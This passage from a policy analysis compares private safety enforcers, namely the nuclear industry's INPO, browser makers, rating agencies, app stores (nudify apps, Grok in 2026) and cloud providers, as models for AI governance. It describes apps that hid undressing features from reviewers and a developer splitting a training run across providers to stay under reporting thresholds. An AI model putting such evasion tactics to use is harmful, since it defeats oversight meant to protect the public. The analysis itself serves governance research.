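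INPO's standards go beyond the legal minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's inspections, in which a team of about 20 people spent five to six weeks on each site every two years, including two weeks at the plant. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers who joined for one inspection and could not come from the company under review.

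INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. About 40% of sites got a 1, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged lower premiums to plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO had to show the insurer an equivalent form of oversight, and none had ever tried. Utilities funded INPO according to how many reactors they owned, so they could not choose a more lenient inspector. INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and matched industry salaries to attract engineers as good as those they inspected.

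Even so, peer pressure could be slow. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant shut in 1987, and INPO helped force out the utility's leadership in 1988. King and Lenox count two occasions when INPO disclosed its own assessment to the NRC, one of which ended in a shutdown order. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

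Safety indicators improved greatly under this system, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). NRC charts show that emergency shutdowns and activations of safety systems also fell steeply from 1985. In 2007 there were about 25 activations across some 104 reactors.

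Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The regulator, the NRC, also changed during the same period, and it credits its own reforms for the improvement, such as placing at least two resident inspectors at each site. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade body, NEI, lists INPO as one cause among several. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) supports the regulator's case, finding that reactors whose operating licences took 10% longer to review had about 4% fewer reportable safety events each month once they were running. That is also a correlation, but it persisted under many statistical controls. The time reactors spend running is also partly a measure of profit, which utilities would have pursued without INPO.

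The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it looks. Roughly 100 reactors have run for more than 45 years, which makes about 4,500 reactor-years. By a standard statistical rule, zero meltdowns in that time are compatible with a true rate as high as one per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years for the whole fleet. There was also a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

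Secrecy helps INPO obtain candid information, but it keeps outsiders from checking the results. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the NRC did not substitute INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But it also reported about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's reports on the same plants and concluded that the regulator had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas the group examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

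INPO's reputation now serves as an argument for less public oversight. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Yet of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The newcomers do not share the older utilities' habits, and some see INPO as more red tape. If both trends continue, the regulator will be relying on a private inspector whose coverage is shrinking.

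### Browser makers and web certificates

Browser makers use exclusion far more readily. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a small signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the name. If an authority issues a thief a certificate for the bank's name, the thief can pose as the bank. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the authorities they trust, and an authority removed from the main lists loses almost all its business.

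The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers both vote, writes the shared rules, called the Baseline Requirements, which have been in force since 2012. A browser maker can also add its own rules. In 2019 the certificate authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit anyway the next year, and the authorities complied.

Certificate authorities pay for their own yearly audits, but browser makers do not depend on the auditors. Since 2018, Chrome has required authorities to enter new certificates in public logs that anyone can search and nobody can alter without detection. An authority that breaks a rule must also post a public incident report, and outside engineers question it about the cause.

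The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, showed why this was needed. An intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that someone used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell browser makers. The Google certificate came to light in late August, when a special check in Chrome for Google's own sites warned an Iranian user. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt within a month. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar had issued for the Dutch government, which had said they were safe, but ended the exemption when the government withdrew that assurance.

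Symantec was a harder test because its certificates made up more than 30% of those in use in early 2015, by Google's count. In January 2017 an outside researcher searching the public logs found certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners responsible for at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec said that only 127 were faulty. Google went ahead with the removal despite Symantec's size, but phased it in until October 2018 so that websites could switch. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a minority stake.

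By 2024 a certificate authority could lose browsers' trust without any known attack on users. Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business. In 2025 Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. In each case certificates issued before the cut-off date kept working until they expired.

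*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar et al., 2018) provides some evidence of better conduct. Kumar and colleagues wrote a program that checks certificates against the written rules, and found that the share with errors had fallen drastically since 2012, to 0.02% in 2017. But most of the improvement came from a few large authorities that issue certificates automatically, and many small ones still made regular mistakes. Automation may therefore explain as much of the improvement as fear of removal does.

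The system also has gaps. In September 2025 engineers noticed that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued certificates without permission for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. Some had been in the public logs for more than a year before anyone reported them. Microsoft trusted Fina, while Google, Apple and Mozilla did not, so only users of Microsoft's list were exposed. Google also has a stake in which authorities it trusts, because it runs one itself. Public logs and incident reports make it easier to see whether Google treats a competitor unfairly.

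### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold their ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when they began charging borrowers instead. The agencies write their own criteria and apply them largely to information that the borrower supplies. A low grade can be a severe penalty because it raises the cost of borrowing, and many regulations used to stop banks or funds from holding low-rated bonds. An agency that graded too generously faced little penalty, because regulations kept up demand for its ratings. Partnoy described this as a regulatory licence.

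Credit ratings of mortgage securities failed disastrously before 2008. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given that grade that year. Flawed models and a nationwide fall in house prices explain part of this, and issuers had paid for corporate bond ratings for the preceding 30 years without ruining them. But mortgage securities were new and hard to judge, and a few large banks arranged most of them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous.

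*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) isolated the effect of charging issuers for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Between those years, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Economists disagree about whether more agencies would have helped. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that where a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the older agencies' grades rose and became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found that this effect vanished once they allowed for lasting differences between industries. In insurance, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P entered a market long served by A.M. Best, it required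 stronger finances for a similar grade, which gave sound insurers a reason to buy a second rating.

Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors rather than borrowers, began to cover that company. A new agency seems to improve ratings when it must win the trust of the people who read them. But another agency that borrowers choose and pay gives them one more place to seek a lenient rating.

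### How the four cases compare with AI

| Enforcer | Can outsiders see breaches? | Is exclusion credible? | Public backing | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Emissions yes, breaches of the codes mostly no | No expulsions in the first decade | Weak: general environmental law | Members, through dues |
| INPO | No, but inspectors, fellow executives and the NRC can | Yes, through insurance and the regulator | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | Utilities, by number of reactors |
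| Browser makers | Yes, in public logs | Yes, and often used | Little | Browser makers; authorities pay the auditors |
| Rating agencies | Only after borrowers default | Weak: a large client can go to another agency | Regulations required ratings but barely policed them | The borrowers they rate |

Responsible Care most resembles the voluntary safety commitments of frontier AI developers, which also promise processes, rely on self-reporting and protect a shared reputation. AI has far fewer firms to watch but no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox could detect the programme's failure only because the law required factories to report emissions whether or not they had joined, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A similar failure in AI could therefore go unnoticed.

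INPO is the closest match for severe risks because frontier AI, like nuclear power, has a small number of sophisticated firms, and its accidents would be rare and catastrophic. But regulation sheltered the utilities from competition, so a manager could show another utility how to run a plant without losing customers. AI developers compete fiercely, and an inspector on loan from a rival would often see trade secrets. They also have no common insurer that can require them to join a body like INPO, and no federal regulator that licenses each model. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* similarly argued that offshore drilling is too fragmented to copy much of the nuclear arrangement.

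**Browser makers** have the same kind of power as app stores, because there are few of them and their refusal to accept a certificate takes effect on almost every user's device. AI gatekeepers have a harder judgement to make. A program can check a certificate against a written rule in a fraction of a second, whereas experts may test a model for weeks and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Models with open weights also don't expire, as every certificate does.

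Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, much as AI developers would choose and pay auditors to certify their models. Investors eventually learn which bonds defaulted and can compare the defaults with the agency's ratings. But a certifier that approves a dangerous model may look reliable for years if nobody misuses the model.

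## App stores

Apple and Google both ban apps that undress people in photographs. In 2026, campaign groups, journalists and a city government repeatedly tested how well the two companies enforced their bans, so there is more evidence about app stores than about most other AI gatekeepers.

### From submission to removal

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* cover safety, performance, business, design and law. Some rules are exact, such as the one that bars loan apps from charging more than 36% a year. Others, such as the one that lets reviewers reject anything "just plain creepy", leave much to the reviewer's judgment.

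To get Larkfoto, the imaginary photo app, into the store, its owners send Apple the finished program, a description of its features and a working account for the reviewer. They must also keep their servers running during the review. Apple then approves or rejects the app, and reviews later updates too. In 2025 Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions, about 25,000 a day, and rejected 23% of them, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Apple can reject an app because it crashes or misstates a price, so the rejection rate does not measure safety enforcement.

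Rejecting an update is a fairly mild penalty because the old version stays in the store. Apple normally allows bug fixes even when an app breaks a guideline, unless the violation concerns law or safety. Removing the app stops new downloads. Closing the developer's account removes everything the developer sells in the store. The developer can regain the account by submitting a written plan of improvements, if Apple accepts the plan and verifies the improvements.

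Developers can appeal an app's removal, but they rarely win. In 2024 they filed 26,224 appeals, according to Gizchina's *App Store 2024*. China accounted for 6,978 appeals and 78 restored apps (1.1%), and the United States for 3,571 appeals and 71 restored apps (2%). These low rates could mean that Apple seldom removes apps wrongly or that appeals seldom correct its mistakes. EU law gives developers a separate complaints procedure, but they used it only 48 times in the year to July 2025, according to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*. Apple took about four days to handle each complaint. Someone whose photograph an app has turned into a fake nude can report the app, but the guidelines offer that person no appeal if Apple leaves it on sale.

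### Grok in January 2026

In January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were asking the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Musk's AI company, xAI, offered Grok inside X and as a separate app, so each app store carried two apps that could make the images.

Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, urged the heads of Apple and Google to remove both apps until Musk dealt with the problem. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Wyden's office, describes their letter, in which they argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple and Google had made those claims in court as well as in public, so their credibility on safety was worth far more to them than the commission on two apps.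 The senators also contrasted the delay with how quickly both stores had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement.

X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then promised to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls the rollout confusing and notes that users could easily get around some of the changes. Both apps stayed in both stores.

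Apple's role became public only in April, when NBC News obtained the company's reply to the senators. Apple had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Both teams submitted updates. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes Apple's finding that X "had substantially resolved its violations" while Grok had not. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned xAI that it might remove the app. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved the second submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

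The best evidence that Apple's threat had an effect is that xAI did more after Apple rejected its update as inadequate. The two-part model predicts that xAI would give way, because it had a lot to lose from Grok's removal and could comply by adding a filter. But xAI was also under pressure from governments and regulators. The British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general had opened investigations, and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether.

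By April the Grok app refused to undress women on both Android phones and iPhones, according to tests in Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. In the same tests, an iPhone app called Uncensored AI used xAI's model to produce a topless picture. The app had first displayed a notice that xAI might process uploaded images, much as Apple's privacy rules require. Its developer said he had not known the model could do this, and he tightened the settings. Apple had obtained a fix to one app, but xAI still supplied other developers with a model that could make such pictures.

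Apple may have kept the threat private because it normally deals with developers in private. A private threat is also easier to drop. If Apple had announced a deadline, it would have had to remove the app or back down publicly, and Grok's owner is rich, combative and well connected. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes a long-standing suspicion that the stores treat large developers leniently. The evidence here is mixed, since Apple also warned some small developers of undressing apps that month instead of removing their apps at once.

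Whatever the reason for the secrecy, it kept other developers from learning from the case what Apple would tolerate, and for about three months it left the public with good grounds to think that Apple had done nothing.

### The audits of January and April 2026

During the argument over Grok, the Tech Transparency Project looked for other apps that did the same thing. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) describes the group as the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability. Its staff searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and tested dozens of the top results along with apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated photographs of fictional women and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features, and where an app had none, they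 relied on the templates it displayed.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published on 27 January, listed 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and spent $117 million in them.

Both totals cover everything people did with the apps, including making dance videos and swapping faces for a joke, so they do not measure abuse. They do put an upper limit on what the stores could have earned. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, or at most about $35 million between them over the apps' whole lives, not counting advertising. The Tech Transparency Project later suggested that this income may explain why the stores were not more vigilant. It seems too small to be the main reason, since each company takes in hundreds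 of billions of dollars a year.

The count also depends on the definition of undressing. The audit included apps that put a woman in a bikini as well as those that showed her naked. Google's rules partly support this wider definition, since they forbid suggestive poses in which the subject is "minimally clothed". They also specifically forbid apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank. Apple at the time relied on its general bans on pornography and offensive content, but Google's more explicit wording did not lead to visibly better enforcement.

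After CNBC and the Tech Transparency Project contacted the stores, Apple said it had removed 28 apps (the project counted 27), and Google removed 31. A large minority of the apps stayed on sale.

In April the group used new accounts to see what an ordinary customer would find. Its staff entered seven search terms in each store and tried the first ten results for each term, including advertisements. Of the 46 different apps that came up in Apple's store, 18 could digitally undress women, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play. That is about 40% in each store, but the search terms included "deepnude" and "AI NSFW", so readers can infer little from this share about photo apps in general. Across the whole investigation, 31 of the undressing apps were rated as suitable for minors.

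The stores also helped people find the apps. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for an undressing app, and Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, including one with a template called "AI remove clothes". Both stores suggested further search terms that led to more such apps, nine in Apple's store and two in Google's.

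Apple removed 15 apps after this audit and Google removed seven. A Google spokesperson said that the company investigates and acts when people report violations, and that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings on Google Play. Apple declined to comment.

Several apps from the January list turned up again in Google's results. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart had produced nudity in January but no longer did when the Tech Transparency Project retested them, though they would still put a woman in a bikini. The developers evidently thought it worth adding a filter to stay in the store. Another app, Reface, offered bikini templates, and its lawyer said Google had investigated and found it fully compliant. If that is right, Google applies its rule more narrowly than the auditors read it, and some of the apps remain on sale because Google and the auditors disagree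 about the rule, not because Google failed to enforce it.

Few of these apps were hard to find. About two in five of the apps tested in the April audit were offenders. The store in the earlier Larkfoto example needed 20 reviews to find one offender, but at the April rate 20 reviews would find eight. The work of reviewing apps is therefore a poor excuse for missing those that appear when someone searches the store for "nudify."

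A separate audit of face-swap apps reached a similar result. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that most could make deepfake nudes, and that people had downloaded the unsafe ones almost 60 million times from Google Play. Many developers advertised the apps on pornography sites while keeping their store descriptions tame.

### San Francisco's demand and Apple's new rules

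In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove apps that digitally undress people. According to PCWPlus' *Az Apple végre törli a vetkőztető appokat*, the office had identified eight on Apple's store and five on Google Play, and accused the companies of earning commission from them. Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple had removed several. Apple maintained that its rules had always prohibited them. A month later it removed another app, which Mendes (2026) describes in *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads* as a tool for making pornographic deepfakes of real people.

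The city attorney listed far fewer apps than the Tech Transparency Project did, but a city attorney can sue. In the model's terms, the city attorney's demand raised the store's expected loss from carrying the apps, while the audits mostly raised the chance of exposure.

Apple also rewrote its rules. In June it had warned that it could remove apps whose developers had no plan for dealing with content violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Larger changes followed on 16 October, which Apple explains on a page of developer news, Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*:

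- **Guideline 1.2** now names nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, as content that apps must actively prevent and remove. A developer who lacks adequate safeguards, or does not fix a violation after a warning, risks removal.
- **Guideline 2.5.19** forbids developers to misrepresent an app during review and change it after approval. Apple can remove the app and expel the developer.

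The second rule is mostly old. The February guidelines already banned hidden features, and developers who broke the ban could lose their accounts. Apple calls the new text a clarification. Guideline 1.2 changed more. It previously required apps with user-generated content to have a filter, a way to report offensive material and a way to block abusive users. It now names the images, which makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance, or to rely on terms of service that forbid nudity while the app produces it on request. DreamFace, Swapify and DuoFace all had such terms when the auditors tested them.

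Apple's rules are weaker outside its own store. In the EU and Japan, developers can also offer iPhone apps through rival marketplaces after a lighter check by Apple. Under the February guidelines, the ban on hidden features applies to those apps, but the ban on pornography does not. In October Apple said it would extend its block on apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children to these other channels. It announced no equivalent block for apps that make nude images of adults without their consent.

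Also in October, the Tech Transparency Project set up accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and found 135 apps across the two stores that could make such images. At least one was rated for children as young as nine. The following month, the same three senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta and asked for answers by 9 December. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026), Apple replied that it had removed 28 of the apps before it received the group's findings, had then acted against the others that broke its rules, and removes developers who add undressing features after review. It also objected that the researchers had used older software without its latest parental controls. Newer controls might have kept the apps from a child, but the apps had still passed review.

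### The hidden network

In November 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics described a network of apps designed to pass review by looking like hairstyle editors or pet portrait makers. Reviewers and most customers saw only those features, while selected users saw a different interface, loaded from a remote server, for making sexual images of real people. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the researchers traced the network to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong.

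AI Forensics found records of 444 related apps. 林 (2026) points out in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that they were not all on sale at once. On 11 September, 27 were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store. Apple removed 19 after the magazine WIRED gave it a list of the web domains involved. Apple said the apps had complied when it reviewed them and that the developers had replaced the web content afterwards. Google had taken down most of the related apps before WIRED asked and did not comment.

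Apple then blocked many apps and developer accounts, possibly including some innocent ones, according to the German article *Nudify-Apps*. Blocking developers by association removes more of a network than testing apps one at a time, but it will also block developers who happened to use the same supplier or code. An appeals process that restores 1 or 2% of apps gives those developers little protection.

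| 2026 | Who found the apps | Apple's store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 47 found, 28 removed | 55 found, 31 removed |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | 18 found, 15 removed | 20 found, 7 removed |
| July | San Francisco city attorney | 8 found, several removed | 5 found |
| September to November | AI Forensics | 21 found, 19 removed | 27 found, most removed before journalists asked |

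Most of the known removals followed a list that outsiders had compiled, which is consistent with app stores responding more to exposure than to harm. Exceptions include Google's early removals from the hidden network and the 28 apps that Apple says it removed before it saw the October audit.

Audits also count only the apps that reached the stores. Nobody outside the companies knows how many undressing apps their reviewers rejected. Apple says it kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues in 2025 and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse, but these categories cover far more than undressing apps.

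### What a reviewer can detect

Larkfoto's phone app is mainly buttons and a text box. The model that edits pictures runs on a server, where the owners can replace it, loosen its filter or add a template at any time without sending Apple an update. A review therefore shows how the app behaved on one day, for one user.

That is enough to catch an app that openly offers the forbidden feature. Bodiva, one of the apps in the January audit, had a template that made a clothed woman appear naked with one tap. A reviewer could have found the template just by opening the menu, unless the developer added it after approval.

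A filter that works most of the time is harder to judge. Suppose Larkfoto adds a filter that fails to block 5% of attempts to undress someone. A reviewer who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance. Results can also differ between versions of the same app. The iPhone version of WonderSnap rejected a request to show a woman topless, but the Android version produced the image.

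Testing before release cannot catch an app whose developer waits for approval before changing it. Guideline 2.5.19 lets Apple punish the developer once it knows about the change, but does not help Apple detect it. To detect such changes, a store has to test apps again after release, from accounts that the developer cannot recognise as the store's. It can also search its own listings, watch where apps are advertising and check whether many supposedly unrelated apps depend on the same servers. Outsiders did much of this work in 2026 with far fewer staff than either company has.

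Even perfect enforcement by app stores would leave other ways to reach undressing tools. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers. More than half said they had used an undressing tool on a picture of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said that many teenagers already know how to reach the tools through websites or messaging apps. The survey does not show how many would give up if the stores removed the apps, but it suggests that removal would deter casual users more than determined ones.

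### Risks other than abusive images

Under its guidelines, Apple also forbids apps that encourage illegal or reckless use of weapons, and it accepts drug dosage calculators only from approved sources such as hospitals and manufacturers. Apps must get a user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Since 16 November 2026, developers have had to declare whether an app includes a virtual companion for sexual or romantic conversation. Apps that include one get a minimum age rating of 18. Apple relies on developers to answer honestly, as it does for other age ratings.

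None of these rules requires anyone to test whether the model behind an app can help a user break into computer networks or make a weapon. A reviewer could ask a chatbot a few dangerous questions, but app reviews are too short for expert testing.

The Grok case shows that a store can make a frontier developer strengthen a safeguard. In principle, Apple could use the same threat to demand that a developer publish its safety tests or report serious incidents. But the evidence against Grok was pictures that anyone could see, and xAI could satisfy Apple with a filter. A developer that refused a more burdensome demand could keep serving customers through its website and business contracts, and removal from the store would not stop it from training its next model.

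Apple also makes the Mac's operating system, which gives it another kind of power over AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. Some Mac programs ask for Full Disk Access, a permission that lets them read a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history and was meant for backup software. Apple says it will make this permission harder to grant by accident because AI agents are becoming more capable. A limit in the operating system still applies if a developer changes the agent on a remote server, while a review before release cannot guarantee that the agent will stay within limits after such a change. Apple's plan would not stop users from granting access deliberately, and it protects only the data on their Macs.

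## Cloud providers

A frontier developer can do without an app store, but it needs tens of thousands of AI chips in one place to train a model. Many developers rent those chips from a cloud company, which can watch a large training run as it happens and could stop it.

### Four roles

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments enlist "compute providers", the companies that supply computing power, to help regulate frontier AI. Governments already use other companies in this way. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities, and banks must look out for money laundering. A compute provider would have four roles:

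| Role | What the provider can observe | What it cannot see without reading customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems against theft and sabotage | Who enters the building, and attempts to break into its network | Whether a developer's employee with a valid login is stealing the model |
| Keeping records | Account holder, payments, type and number of chips, hours of use | What the model is for and what it can do |
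| Verifying customers' claims | Identity documents, total computation, and probably whether the chips are training a model or running one | Which data went into the model, and whether the developer ran a particular safety test |
| Enforcing rules by limiting or ending access | Whether the customer has stopped using its chips | Whether the customer has copied the model and is running it elsewhere |

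The third role limits the fourth, because a provider can enforce a rule only if it can check compliance. It can enforce "report any training run above this size" because it can measure size, but it can't enforce "test the model for dangerous abilities before release" unless the developer lets it inspect the workload. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it, will eventually let developers prove compliance with such rules without revealing their code, but this needs more research.

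Some developers own their data centres, and some cloud companies train frontier models themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal use, so that no company could avoid them by claiming to have no customers. But a company that reports on itself has much less reason to investigate thoroughly.

### From computation to chip-hours

Regulators usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that providers can convert chip-hours into operations, so they would need little new data to apply a threshold set in operations.

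Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rating of Nvidia's H100, but spends much of its time waiting for data and achieves 40% of that. In an hour it completes

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations

and the whole run takes

1.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ = 125 million chip-hours.

On 50,000 chips that is 104 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $250 million.

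If the law required a report above 10²⁶ operations, the level in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the run would pass the threshold on day 58, after about 69 million chip-hours by the same conversion. The provider could alert the government with more than six weeks of training left. It would not have to guess the chips' efficiency for most customers. Even chips that never waited for data would need 28 million chip-hours to reach the threshold, so the provider could ignore every account that used less.

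A developer that wants to avoid the report can divide the work:

| Providers sharing the run equally | Chip-hours at each | Operations at each | Reported above 10²⁶? | Reported above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 62.5 million | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 19 | 6.6 million | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Training at two sites at once is difficult because current methods work best when the chips are close together. Training at one site and then the other is much easier, because the developer can stop halfway, save the model and continue at the second provider. For a model with a trillion parameters, the saved files might come to 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can move in about three hours.

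A threshold of 10²⁵, which the EU's AI Act uses, would make splitting impractical, since few developers could find 19 suitable providers. It would also catch many more ordinary customers. Providers could instead compare records. Egan and Heim recommended this kind of cooperation, along with government guidance on how competitors can share such information without breaking antitrust law.

### Know-your-customer rules

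American efforts to make cloud companies identify their customers began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, after Russian-linked hackers had broken into government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identification rules for foreign cloud customers. According to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), the effort stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected.

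Export controls revived the idea of having cloud providers check their customers. From October 2022 the United States barred sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim proposed that providers verify the identity of anyone using computing power above a threshold, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because those customers would then build their own capacity or rent it elsewhere. They also argued that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a chip sold to China can't be taken back.

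In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required cloud providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to find out who ultimately owned each account. When a foreign customer trained a large AI model, the provider would have had to report the expected amount of computation, the dates and the customer's security practices. The rule would also have covered resellers and let the government order a provider to close an account.

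The draft rule appears never to have been finalized. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reporting of training runs. Trump himself had issued the 2021 order on identity checks, but Microsoft was still asking for a legal mandate in December 2026.

In August 2024 Reuters reported, from Chinese tender documents, that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000 for access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary. US law barred selling those chips to China but not renting them out remotely, so the deal was apparently legal. At $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²² operations, which is one five-thousandth of the reporting threshold in the example above. A rule on large training runs would therefore have missed the university, though an identity check might have found it if the check extended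 to the intermediary's customers.

Microsoft has supported customer screening since 2023. In testimony to a Senate committee that September, Microsoft (2023) asked Congress to require AI developers to know their customers, their cloud and their content. Its president, Brad Smith, renewed the request on 8 December 2026 as part of a five-step plan. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) describes the plan, which also includes legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government testing of frontier models. The white paper behind the plan, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), proposes extending screening from frontier-scale computing to anyone with special access to high-risk AI capabilities. It also proposes that providers watch for signs of misuse after the first check.

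Smith links screening to China and to open-weight models. He described it as an extra layer of protection for models that anyone can download, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Running a very large open model still takes a lot of hardware, and a cloud company that rents out that hardware can ask customers who they are.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects Microsoft of trying to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The article describes Microsoft's push for rules as sudden, though its call for customer screening, at least, was three years old. The suspicion is still reasonable, because a large cloud company can spread the cost of a screening department over far more customers than a small one can. But Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI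 is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers.

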